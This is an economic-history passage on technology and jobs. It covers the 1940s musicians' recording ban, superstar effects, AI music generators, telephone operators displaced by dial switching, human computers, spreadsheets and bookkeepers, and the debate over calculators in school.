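### The recording ban

James Petrillo, who led the Chicago branch, had been making a different argument since 1929. He said that musicians who made records, unlike weavers faced with the power loom, were helping to build the machine that replaced them, and he concluded that they should stop. In 1937 he banned recording in Chicago for eighteen months, which cost his members about $250,000 in wages. He became president of the AFM in 1940, and on 1 August 1942 its members stopped making records throughout the United States and Canada.

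Most of the public opposed the ban. In a Gallup poll that summer, 73 per cent wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo, and only 12 per cent did not. The Justice Department sued and lost. In 1944 President Roosevelt asked the union to go back to work on terms set by a wartime labour board, but Petrillo refused. The ban succeeded despite public opposition, while the campaign that had the public's sympathy got almost nothing.

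It succeeded because record companies still needed players. A cinema in 1930 could do without its own orchestra for good because its music now came from Hollywood. Record companies had built up a large stockpile of recordings that could last them a while, but they could not sell a new song until someone recorded it. Some used choral backing for singers in place of a band, until Petrillo warned the singers off. Others issued records by musicians under false names, but neither approach was an adequate substitute.

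Decca gave in first, in September 1943, and was soon recording almost all the new songs. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944 while Decca grew. They signed after the violinist Jascha Heifetz had ended his long exclusive arrangement with RCA Victor and begun recording for Decca, and others seemed likely to follow.

The film music ban that the St Louis branch wanted in 1929 might well have failed. Weber feared that the studios, which needed only a couple of hundred players, would offer good ones annual salaries to leave the union. By 1942 the AFM had organised nearly every professional player in the country, including the Boston Symphony, which had held out for decades. Most musicians earned more from live engagements than from records, and players expelled from the union for recording could no longer get live work. British musicians also agreed to stop making records for export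 to America. This kind of bargaining power depends on controlling something the other side cannot get elsewhere.

The companies agreed to pay a fee on every record into a fund that the union controlled. The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent disc to five cents on a two-dollar one, and the union used the money to pay musicians for live performances. Some 600 companies eventually signed. After Congress restricted union-run funds in 1947, Petrillo called a second ban, which lasted for most of 1948. It led to the creation of the Music Performance Trust Fund, which still exists. The new fund had an independent trustee, paid for free concerts and could hire non-union musicians.

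The fund was an unusual kind of redirection because the musicians who made records, most of them successful, gave up two years of recording income to help colleagues who would never record. But it did not restore the lost jobs. Brooks considers the attempt to stop recording doomed, and the union abandoned one of its main aims, to stop radio stations playing records. The settlement did not cover the stations. The union kept pressing them to hire more players, but of more than 2,100 stations licensed in 1949, only 501 employed musicians throughout the year, with 2,450 steady jobs in total.

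In the mid-1950s the union began diverting money that studio musicians regarded as their own, including payments for films shown on television, into the funds. Players in Los Angeles rebelled, formed a rival union and in 1958 won the right to represent musicians at the major film studios.

### Why a few performers earn so much

Recording reduced the number of jobs and also concentrated earnings in a few performers, because technology let each of them reach a much larger audience. Economists call this the superstar effect, and Sherwin Rosen set out the theory in 1981. He was puzzled that first-rank performers earned so much more than second-rank ones when most consumers "would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between them, a phrase quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*.

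Two conditions produce the effect. First, quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre concerts are not as good as one excellent one. Second, a performer can serve a larger audience at little extra cost.

Suppose that a hundred towns each have one singer, who earns $300 a week by filling a 300-seat hall at a dollar a seat. The best singer is only slightly better than the rest, which is worth perhaps a few extra cents a ticket. Now suppose that a broadcast can carry any singer to all hundred towns, also for a dollar a listener. Audiences have no reason to accept the second best, so the best singer can earn up to $30,000 a week. The other ninety-nine sing as well as before but lose most of their customers, because distance no longer protects them from competition.

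Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, tested this theory using early American television. It was a good test because stations at first had to film live and locally, so a new station gave entertainers in its city a potential audience of the whole local population. The government decided where stations opened, under rules that ignored local economic conditions. It then halted the rollout when signals began to interfere, so some places that were about to get a station did not.

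Koenig could therefore compare cities that got a station with cities that did not, before and after it opened. Entertainers' pay did not rise in cities that narrowly missed out on a station, which is evidence that television caused the rise elsewhere. As a further check, Koenig shows that the local effect on top pay disappeared after the videotape recorder let producers move filming to New York and Los Angeles in the later 1950s.

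In cities with a station, the share of local entertainers in the top 1 per cent of all American earners roughly doubled. Pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers rose by about 17 per cent, according to König's summary of an earlier version (2020). Gains shrank quickly further down the pay scale, and the number of middle-income jobs fell.

To measure the harm, Koenig compared areas that could receive a television signal with areas that could not. Where the signal arrived, employment in local entertainment fell by about 13 per cent and spending at county fairs by 5 per cent. The harm was greatest for live shows that resembled television and smaller for more immersive ones.

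This is much better evidence than the story of any one famous performer, because it includes people who lost out and never became known. But it covers all kinds of entertainers and compares snapshots of the workforce, so it cannot show what happened to those who left. The effect also depends on talent being hard to replace, so Koenig expects it to be smaller in trades where people can learn the skills and workers are nearly interchangeable.

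### Concerts and recordings since 1999

For much of the late twentieth century, bands often toured to sell albums. File-sharing reversed this. The American record industry's sales peaked at $14.6 billion in 1999 and had fallen to less than half of that by 2014. Streaming subscriptions then raised them to $17.7 billion in 2024, which is still about a third below the peak after inflation.

Concert revenue, by contrast, rose. The trade publication Pollstar put ticket sales for the world's hundred biggest tours at $9.5 billion in 2024, up from about $5.5 billion in 2019. The economist Alan Krueger found in *Rockonomics* (2019) that 48 of the highest-earning musicians who toured in 2017 made on average 80 per cent of their income from touring, 15 per cent from recordings and 5 per cent from songwriting and publishing rights. Free or cheap copies had made recorded performances less valuable, but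 nobody could copy the experience of attending a concert.

Concerts can concentrate income among superstars too, so musicians in general may not benefit. Amplifiers and video screens let one singer perform to 70,000 people, and recordings and social media draw them all to the same singer. Krueger found that the top 1 per cent of performers took 26 per cent of concert revenue in 1982 and 60 per cent in 2017. Taylor Swift's Eras Tour sold just over $2 billion of tickets for 149 concerts in 2023 and 2024.

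Most musicians earn little from music. In a 2018 American survey that Krueger helped run, the median musician made about $21,000 a year from music, and live performance was the most common source. Britain's 2023 Musicians' Census found an average income from music of £20,700, and more than half of respondents needed other work as well. Both surveys relied on volunteers, so they are only a rough guide. Many of the small venues where these musicians play also struggle financially. According to the Music Venue Trust, a British charity, 44 per cent of small venues lost money in 2024, and the average profit margin was about 0.5 per cent.

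### Generative music

Programs such as Suno and Udio, which became popular in 2024, produce a finished song, with vocals, from a short written description. They need no new performance, whereas Vitaphone, a recording system of the 1920s, still needed an orchestra to play the score once.

The number of songs has grown very fast. The streaming service Deezer, which uses software to detect AI-generated tracks, said in January 2025 that it was receiving about 10,000 of them a day, a tenth of all new uploads. A year later it was receiving about 60,000 a day, or 39 per cent. But in November 2025 Deezer estimated that these tracks made up only about 0.5 per cent of streams. It judged up to 70 per cent of those streams to be fraudulent, with people using automated accounts to play their own tracks and collect royalties. Deezer is a fairly small service and its detector may miss some tracks, so the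 true share of listening could be higher, but it is still far below the share of uploads.

Streaming fraud takes money from other musicians because services generally divide a fixed pool of money according to each track's share of plays. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Michael Smith with collecting more than $10 million by using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Deezer says it excludes the fraudulent plays it finds from royalty payments.

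AI-generated songs get few plays, probably more because the artists are unfamiliar than because people dislike the music. In a survey that Ipsos ran for Deezer in 2025, 97 per cent of 9,000 people in eight countries could not reliably tell AI-generated songs from human ones. Most people listen to artists they already know, and a new song by an unknown human gets hardly any plays either. Rosen's theory suggests that familiarity should protect stars best. Composers of background music for advertisements have much less protection, much as cinema pianists did in 1927, because the customer wants forty seconds of cheerful music and does not care who made it.

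The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. The agreements included compensation and licences for new services, and the record companies said that artists could choose whether to let users generate music with their voices or songs. Universal's agreement with Udio also stopped users from taking the music they generated off the platform, which limits how much it can compete with ordinary releases.

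These deals are a little like the 1944 settlement, since in both cases the owner of a machine agreed to pay for the music it depended on. But the union won the 1944 settlement because the companies needed musicians to keep playing. A generator learns from existing recordings, so Suno could continue even if every session player stopped work. Record companies own most of the valuable recordings, so the power to refuse has moved from performers to copyright owners. How much of the money reaches a drummer who played on a record in 1985 depends on contracts that the drummer usually had no part in negotiating.

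Few studies have yet measured how all this has affected musicians' incomes. The most widely quoted figure is a forecast from a December 2024 study for CISAC, an international body representing songwriters' royalty societies, that 24 per cent of music creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028. CISAC has an interest in stronger copyright protection. Streaming payments have kept rising so far. Spotify says it paid the music industry about $10 billion in 2024 and $11 billion in 2025. Those totals would not reveal a loss among composers of advertising or library music, who have the most to fear and are paid mostly by commission or licence fee.

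Live performance is the obvious place for musicians to turn, and it should work well for those with devoted fans. But it may not protect everyone. Sound film displaced cinema orchestras, which performed live for audiences who had come to see the film. Wedding bands and hotel pianists may be in the same position if the guests mainly want pleasant background music, and recordings have already taken much of that work. Live music is safest where people buy tickets to see the musicians, and a small share of musicians make most of the money from such tickets.

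British venues and promoters have begun trying to share some of the money from the biggest concerts. In 2024 the government backed a levy on arena and stadium tickets, and campaigners asked for £1 from each one to support small venues, artists and promoters. The principle is close to the one that Petrillo forced on the record companies eighty years earlier, except that this levy is voluntary and the money comes from live shows.

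## Telephone operators and automatic switching

Telephone operators appear in far fewer popular accounts of automation than painters or musicians, but economists know much more about what happened to the operators. Dial telephones reached different American towns on known dates, and the census recorded women's jobs before and after. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used those records to study both the operators who lost their jobs and the younger women who would have taken the same job a few years later, and found that the two groups fared very differently.

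### The switchboard and the dial

Before dial telephones, a caller lifted the receiver and told an operator whom to ring. Every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at the local exchange, and the operator joined two lines by plugging a wire into a socket. If the other person's line ran to a different exchange, a second operator had to help.

The difficulty of this work grew faster than the number of telephones. N subscribers form N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and nearly 50 million for the 10,000 that a typical exchange could serve. Exchanges didn't need a wire for every pair, but as the network grew, operators had more switchboard positions to learn and more calls required several operators.

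The first operators were men and boys, but telephone companies soon preferred women. According to a history of the job by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the companies thought women were more polite, patient and reliable, and could pay them less. Companies looked for good eyesight, clear handwriting, quick arithmetic and an even temper. AT&T, which ran most of the network, hired no Black operators until after 1940. Former operators remembered the job as better paid and more interesting than factory work. It was also exhausting, and as many as 40 per cent of operators left in a year.

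By 1920 the telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators. Of young, white, American-born women with jobs, 4 per cent were operators, and for those aged 16 to 20 it was the most common job in any single industry. Far more women had done the job at some time, because companies had to replace operators who left. If 40 of every 100 left each year, a company would need 400 replacements in a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14 per cent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

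Inventors had a working automatic switch by the early 1890s. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to connect the two lines. AT&T experimented with this equipment from 1902 but found that operators were cheaper and gave better service. It reconsidered as switchboards in large cities became overloaded. In 1917 its engineers began recommending automatic switching for those cities, expecting it to reduce the number of operators there by up to 80 per cent.

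Preparing an exchange for automatic switching took two or three years, but the change, called a cutover, took a few minutes. Technicians cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new machinery. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, but that work needed fewer women, with more experience. Maintaining the machines also created new jobs, nearly all for men.

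AT&T converted its last exchange to automatic switching in 1978, about sixty years after the conversions began, so the national change was as slow as the one in English bootmaking. The slow pace did little to help individual operators, because the exchange in a given town usually switched overnight.

### Comparing towns and following women

Lawrence and Lowell are similar manufacturing towns in Massachusetts, ten miles apart. Lawrence got dial telephones in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939. Subtracting the change in the number of young women working in Lowell by 1930 from the change in Lawrence gives a rough estimate of the dial's effect. The comparison with Lowell is needed because more girls everywhere were staying in school, which could also have reduced the number working in Lawrence.

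Feigenbaum and Gross made this kind of comparison across 2,845 towns and cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had a cutover by 1940. They found the cutover dates in AT&T's archives and in local newspapers, after reviewing more than 26,000 pages.

The comparison could have been distorted if AT&T chose towns where work was already plentiful. It did convert larger places first, so the comparison adjusts for population. Young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups of towns before conversion, and allowing for expected local job growth made no difference to the results. The choice of towns was still not random, but these checks remove the most likely source of error.

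Following individual women was harder because most of them changed their surnames when they married. Searching a later census for a woman's maiden name could find nobody, or the wrong person. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with FamilySearch, a public website where people build family trees and attach census records to their relatives. They traced about 27,500 operators from one census to the next and compared them with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

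Feigenbaum and Gross traced only about one in six of the operators they looked for. Since people usually add their own ancestors to family trees, women without children may well be underrepresented, and those women were probably more likely to have made a career at the switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace, which should correct some of this. They also found that women in towns with a cutover were no easier or harder to trace than women elsewhere.

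### Women already working as operators

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in a town fell at once by between 50 and 80 per cent.

Even in towns that kept manual switchboards, only about a quarter of the women working as operators were still operators at the next census, ten years later. Switching to automatic exchanges reduced that share by about 8 percentage points, or a third.

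Women over 25 lost the most. With a cutover, about 27 of every 100 were still operators ten years later, compared with about 40 who would have been without one. More than half of this difference came from women who no longer had any job. The effect on whether younger operators were still working was smaller and less certain.

Operators who kept working were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. On average, a cutover left them in occupations whose typical pay was about 5 per cent lower.

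These figures probably understate what the women lost. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned every woman the 1940 median wage for women in her occupation. An operator with fifteen years' experience who started again as a junior typist therefore counts as earning a typical typist's wage. The census also came only once a decade, so a woman who spent two years out of work and then found a job looks the same as one who was never unemployed.

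For a smaller survey, published in 1933, the US Women's Bureau asked 78 displaced operators in two cities what they were doing a year later. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had jobs elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices, seven at the private switchboards of other businesses and four in factories. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before, even though the telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them work.

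Very few of the women who lost their jobs to the dial found work on private switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross found that women displaced by a cutover were hardly more likely to have such a job ten years later than operators in other towns. The number of operators outside the telephone industry did grow, from under 6,000 in 1920 to 41,000 in 1940, and ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article from an online history of engineering, reports that many operators found work in office buildings. But offices would have hired some operators for their private switchboards with or without the dial.

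### Young women who came later

The dial shut many beginners out of the job, even though the total number of operators fell only modestly. The telephone industry had 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, a fall of 16 per cent. Over the same decade, the number of operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of older women from the same group rose from about 60,000 to 92,000. Total numbers then grew again, and according to ETHW, AT&T had more than 350,000 operators at the peak in the late 1940s. Much of the network was still manual, and wartime limits on copper had stopped new cutovers to dial.

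The loss of these jobs after a cutover did not noticeably reduce employment among the next cohort of young women, who were also no more likely to be married or in school than the cohort before them. The table gives Feigenbaum and Gross's estimates of how the work these women did changed, per 1,000 young white, American-born women with jobs.

| Occupation | Ages 16 to 20 | Ages 21 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
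| Telephone operators | −18.8 | −11.6 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +4.9 | +5.5 |
| Restaurant workers | +12.0 | +4.4 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Sales clerks | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Other office clerks | −2.1 | −3.1 |

The smaller changes could easily be due to chance. The clearest increases are in restaurant work for both groups and in secretarial work for the older one. Secretarial work paid about as well as switchboard work, and restaurant work paid less. The typical pay of the occupations that 16-to-20-year-olds entered fell by about 2 per cent, so some newcomers were also worse off, though by less than the women before them.

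The best estimate of the effect on total employment is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9. The lost operator jobs had employed about 0.7 per cent of all young women in the group, so by the usual statistical standard the data cannot quite rule out that every lost job left one more young woman without work.

The pattern of jobs makes it unlikely that the would-be operators simply stayed at home. If they had, every other occupation would have made up a slightly larger share of the remaining jobs. Secretarial work would have gained about 2 places per 1,000 across both age groups, and restaurant work less than 1. In fact, they gained about 5 and 8 respectively, which is hard to explain unless women who would otherwise have been operators took those jobs.

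Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that newcomers got work only by accepting lower wages or pushing other people out. Young white women's share of jobs in these occupations did not rise, so they do not seem to have displaced Black women or anyone else. The wage evidence is weaker because it comes from a single year and only 72 recent cutovers. Wages could have fallen by up to 10 per cent without the study detecting it.

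### Where the new jobs came from

The jobs that replaced operating had to come from employers outside the telephone industry. Young women were no more likely to get other telephone jobs after a cutover to dial service. AT&T usually raised its charges when it introduced the dial, so there were no cheaper calls to stimulate business. Dialing also saved little time, less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. The portrait trade in the earlier example could grow because its customers got a lower price, which telephone customers did not.

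Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many of them. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor who had never had a stenographer, for example, might now hire one to take notes on patients. Some employers may have wanted this help for years but could not compete with the telephone company for staff.

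This explanation is plausible but indirect, because the census recorded people's occupations and industries but not their tasks. It also fits secretaries better than waitresses, whose numbers did not grow in new industries in the same way. Drugstores were starting to serve food in these years, but the study did not establish a link between that and the cutovers. The study provides stronger evidence that a town could lose one of its most common jobs for young women and still employ as many of them as before.

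The timing helped a great deal because office work was expanding. About a fifth of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly half did by 1950. Girls were also staying in school longer, which prepared more of them to type and keep records. Because AT&T hired almost only white, American-born women, those who lost this opportunity had more alternatives than most working women did.

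### Why both results can be true

The good result and the bad one concern different people. A woman who was 30 when her exchange closed in 1928 was 42 at the 1940 census, so her being out of work then would not lower the employment rate of women aged 16 to 25.

The older operators also had more to lose. A girl of 17 who found that the exchange was not hiring could learn to type instead, without giving anything up. The older women had spent years learning a skill that few other employers wanted, and most towns had only one telephone company. Some moved away after a cutover, which was unusual when few people expected women to have long careers.

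High turnover kept the number of women badly hurt by automatic switching fairly small. So many operators left every year that a company that knew the date of a cutover two years ahead could reduce much of its workforce just by not replacing them. But this did little to protect the women who wanted to stay.

The newcomers' success depended on the availability of work that a dial exchange could not do, such as taking dictation or serving lunch, and on employers wanting more staff. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, adjusted less well. Young women's employment did fall after a cutover in the places where the Great Depression began most severely.

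## Calculators, human computers and arithmetic in school

Until the 1950s, a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living. In the United States many of them were women, as were telephone operators, and machines eventually took over nearly all their work. When telephone exchanges switched to the dial, the new maintenance jobs went to men, but some human computers had an advantage when laboratories bought electronic computers. The laboratories needed people who could break a calculation into steps for the machine, and their human computers already worked from such steps every day.

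Almost everyone also learns to calculate at school. When pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, parents and teachers worried that children who relied on them might never learn to do arithmetic themselves. Similar worries had hardly come up with photography or the telephone dial.

### How a large calculation became small jobs

Sailors, astronomers and engineers used to rely on printed tables of logarithms, sines and star positions, and people had to calculate every number in them. David Alan Grier's *When Computers Were Human* (2005) is the main history of these people. In 1757 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues, Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, divided the work of predicting the return of Halley's comet. Their date was wrong by about a month. The New Atlantis quotes Grier's view that Clairaut's more important innovation was splitting a long calculation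 into pieces that several people could do at once.

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony used Adam Smith's ideas about the division of labour to produce nineteen volumes of mathematical tables for the revolutionary government, according to PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society*. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a small group of skilled calculators turned them into worksheets. Several dozen others, including out-of-work hairdressers, then did only the addition and subtraction.

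Addition and subtraction were enough because of the method of differences. Take the cubes of the first five whole numbers, then the gaps between them, then the gaps between those gaps, and so on:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
- Third differences: 6, 6

For cubes, the third difference is always 6. To find the next cube, a worker adds 6 to 24 to get 30, adds 30 to 61 to get 91, and adds 91 to 125 to get 216, which is 6 × 6 × 6. The worker doesn't need to multiply or know what a cube is. With logarithms and sines, the differences never become exactly constant, but they come close enough over a short stretch of the table. A mathematician can therefore work out new starting values at intervals and leave the numbers in between to people who can add.

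The largest American example was the Mathematical Tables Project, which the Works Progress Administration, a Depression relief agency, opened in New York in 1938. The mathematicians Gertrude Blanch and Ida Rhodes led it. Very few of the hundreds of people they supervised had studied mathematics, according to The New Inquiry's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*. People who had mastered only addition did much of the work and were not allowed to subtract, Stern notes in a review of *When Computers Were Human*. In Grier's account, workers wrote positive numbers in black and negative numbers in red. When workers in the addition group had to combine a black number with a red one, they passed the sheet to the subtraction group.

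By 1940 the project still had more than 300 human computers, half of whom used only pencil and paper, according to The Christian Science Monitor. IBM began selling its first large scientific computer, the 701, in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all such work.

Blanch and Rhodes benefited from the change. Rhodes became one of the first people to design programs for the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, and Blanch later directed numerical work for the government and the Air Force. Their job had been to turn a mathematical problem into instructions that a person could follow without understanding them, which is close to what a programmer does. The people in the addition group had no such advantage, because adding was what the machines did best. Nobody seems to have traced those workers through the census as Feigenbaum and Gross traced the telephone operators. The WPA closed in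 1943, during a wartime labour shortage, so most of them probably had to find other work before an electronic machine could have replaced them.

### The women computers at Langley

The best-known human computers worked at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, the main research centre of the agency that became NASA in 1958. Five women formed its first computing pool in 1935. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) reports that the laboratory had trained about 400 computers by 1946. They read pressure measurements off films from wind-tunnel tests, did calculations with slide rules and desk calculating machines, and plotted the results on graphs. Engineers had previously done this work themselves. According to a 1942 report, computers could do more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day.

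Most of the women had degrees, often in mathematics or science, so they were much better placed than the workers in New York to move to other work. The laboratory nevertheless classed them as "subprofessional" in the 1940s and paid a junior computer $1,440 a year, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers at $2,600. It was still a good job compared with the others open to women. Rowena Becker had earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina before she joined in 1942.

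Langley also hired Black women with degrees and put them in a separate section called West Computing. They did the same work as the white computers but had to use separate cafeteria tables and toilets. One woman applied for a job in the chemistry division, but the laboratory sent her to West Computing because the division did not employ Black people in that job.

Electronic machines arrived slowly at Langley. The first, a Bell computer that read punched tape, came in 1947, and a group of women headed by Sara Bullock programmed it. When managers assigned Kathleen Wicker to an early machine in the mid-1950s, she hardly knew what a computer was. "I thought it was a woman," she recalled, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*. Langley was still hiring human computers in 1967, so they could learn programming while their old work was still there, unlike telephone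 operators, who lost their jobs on the night of the cutover.

Dorothy Vaughan's career is the clearest example of redirection. She became head of West Computing in 1949 and was the agency's first Black manager. The Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer* says that as demand for hand calculation fell, she joined a new division that worked with electronic computers and became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN. She kept skilled and interesting work but lost her authority over other people. NASA's biography of her says she sought another management post after West Computing closed in 1958 and never got one.

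Some other famous careers are weaker evidence about automation. Katherine Johnson, who calculated trajectories for the first American astronauts, spent only a few weeks in West Computing in 1953 before she moved to a flight research group. She moved because engineers wanted her there, and no machine had taken her previous job. Christine Darden, whom Langley hired as a computer in 1967, had already studied programming at college. Her main obstacle was the laboratory's job ladder, and after five years without promotion she transferred to research on sonic booms. She eventually earned a doctorate and became an engineer.

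Nobody knows what share of the women made such a move. McLennan and Gainer relied largely on interviews and an unpublished study by Beverly Golemba, and women with long careers at Langley must have been the easiest to find. The Human Computer Project is still trying to recover the names of everyone who did this work between the 1930s and the 1980s. Without a complete list, nobody can work out how many became programmers or engineers, stayed in lower grades, or left. Many of those who left would have gone anyway, when the war ended or when they had children.

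A wartime project in Philadelphia suggests how few programming jobs there could be at first for human computers. Nearly 200 women there calculated the paths of artillery shells for the Army, as the historian Jennifer Light describes in *When Computers Were Women* (1999). When the Army needed operators for ENIAC, the electronic machine that would take over those calculations, it chose six of the women, who became some of the world's first programmers. Others learned programming later, as more machines appeared, but replacing a large office of human computers did not require an equal number of programmers.

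### Bookkeepers and accountants after the spreadsheet

Far more people calculated for businesses than for laboratories, and US employment figures cover them much better. In 1979 Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet for personal computers. A spreadsheet is a grid in which each cell holds a number or a formula that refers to other cells. When a user changes one number, every cell that depends on it changes too. On paper, a new interest rate could mean rubbing out and recalculating an entire budget.

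The table uses annual averages from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. It starts in 1983, when Lotus 1-2-3 was bringing spreadsheets into ordinary offices, and stops in 2000, shortly before the government changed its occupational categories. Financial analysts had no separate category until then, so the table uses financial managers as the nearest substitute.

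| Occupation | 1983 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,970,000 | 1,719,000 | −13% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,105,000 | 1,592,000 | +44% |
| Financial managers | 357,000 | 784,000 | +120% |
| All employed people | 100.8 million | 135.2 million | +34% |

Clerks' share of all jobs fell from 1.95 per cent to 1.27 per cent. This is a steeper decline than the first line shows, because total employment grew by a third.

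The usual explanation is that the spreadsheet took over the clerk's arithmetic and made the accountant's judgement more useful. Somebody still had to decide which costs to forecast and what formula linked them. Because trying a different assumption now took seconds, managers who used to ask for one budget could ask for ten. *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, a 1984 article by the journalist Steven Levy, described businesspeople already doing this. If this explanation is right, demand for financial analysis was elastic, and the spreadsheet displaced clerks but benefited accountants by complementing their work.

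This is plausible, but the table can't prove it. Small firms also bought bookkeeping programs such as QuickBooks, which recorded transactions and produced accounts automatically, and these may well have replaced more clerks than spreadsheets did. Other companies sent their payroll to specialist firms. Finance was growing quickly and tax law was not getting simpler, so the country would probably have needed more accountants even if everyone had kept using paper. Some employers may simply have given better titles to the same jobs. Economists could compare towns that had the telephone dial with towns that did not, but they can't make the same comparison for spreadsheets, which reached every American city at about the same time.

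Young women who might once have become bookkeepers probably trained as accountants instead, much as would-be telephone operators became secretaries. About nine in ten clerks were women, and women's share of accountants rose from 39 to 57 per cent. That works out at about 475,000 more female accountants, or nearly the whole increase in the profession. These figures don't show that clerks themselves became accountants, which is much less likely. An accountant usually needs a degree, and a clerk of 45 would have had to go back to college to compete with the American women who were graduating in business subjects in much greater numbers than before.

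The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the gap to keep widening between 2024 and 2034, with the number of bookkeeping clerks falling by about 6 per cent and the number of accountants rising by about 5 per cent. Those projections assume that accountants will keep the tasks that software has not yet taken over.

### The dispute over calculators in school

A basic pocket calculator cost more than $100 in 1971 and about $10 five years later. Schools had to decide what to do about a machine that could answer most of the questions in an arithmetic textbook. In 1974 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main American association of mathematics teachers, encouraged its members to use calculators in class. But in a survey that the magazine *Mathematics Teacher* published soon afterwards, 72 per cent of respondents opposed giving every seventh-grade pupil a calculator.

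Opponents of calculators in school thought that children needed a lot of practice to learn number facts and written methods, and would not do it if a button gave them the answer. They also argued that a child who had never learned 7 × 8 would not notice a wrong answer after pressing the wrong key. Supporters replied that pupils spent years practising long division that adults no longer did by hand. They said that with a calculator, a class could use realistic figures instead of ones chosen to come out evenly, and spend its time on what the problem meant.

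The argument over calculators in school became bitter. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended them at every level of school. A group of teachers led by the textbook author John Saxon picketed its 1986 conference in Washington with the slogan "The button's nothin' 'til the brain's trained".

By then researchers had run dozens of trials comparing pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who did not. A meta-analysis combines the results of many such studies by putting them on one scale, usually the effect size. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 15 points and the calculator group scores 3 points higher on average, the effect size is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2.

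In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis of 79 research reports, which grew out of Hembree (1984), *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*. In tests without calculators, pupils of average ability who had used them in lessons did slightly better at basic skills than those who had not. The effect size was about 0.14, enough to put the average calculator user ahead of 56 per cent of the other group. When pupils could use calculators in the test, the advantage was much larger, around 0.6 for computation.

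The exception was fourth grade (ages nine and ten), where average pupils who used calculators over a long period did worse by about 0.15 when working without them.

Aimee Ellington repeated the analysis in 2003 with 54 studies, most of them more recent. When tests allowed calculators, pupils who had used them in lessons were ahead by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in both computation and problem solving. When tests did not allow them, some skills improved by up to about 0.2 and others hardly changed, but Ellington found no skill that calculators had harmed.

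A test taken with a calculator measures the pupil and the machine together, so higher computation scores are to be expected. Only a test taken without one shows what the pupil has learned. Judged by those tests, the critics were wrong about most children and most grades, although the gains were too small to justify the more enthusiastic claims made by supporters of calculators.

The two reviews are less independent than they look. Ellington based hers on her doctoral thesis, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), which Dessart also supervised, and she followed Hembree's methods. Most of the trials lasted weeks or months, and they tested calculators alongside ordinary teaching, with a teacher deciding when pupils could use them. They cannot show what would happen to children who had a calculator from the age of five and never practised arithmetic.

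### What schools stopped teaching and what they kept

As calculators spread, schools dropped the most laborious calculations first. Pupils no longer learned to look up logarithms in a table and estimate values between the entries, use a slide rule, or work out square roots by hand. In 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics' curriculum standards recommended spending less time on long division and complicated pencil-and-paper sums, and more on estimation, mental arithmetic, data and choosing how to calculate. The SAT, the main American college entrance test, began to allow calculators in 1994.

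Schools continued to teach basic arithmetic after calculators became common. The Common Core standards, which most American states adopted in 2010, required children to memorize their multiplication tables and to divide large numbers on paper by about age twelve. In 2014 England went further and banned calculators in its national mathematics tests for eleven-year-olds. Even most advocates of calculators wanted children to be able to estimate answers.

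When calculators took over calculation, schools redirected pupils' time to other tasks, such as deciding what to calculate and judging whether the answer made sense. They could do this because calculators couldn't do those tasks.

### What happens when AI helps with the problem

A pupil can copy a word problem into an AI chatbot and get back the method, the working and the answer. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects learning, in an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The study appeared in a scientific journal in 2025.

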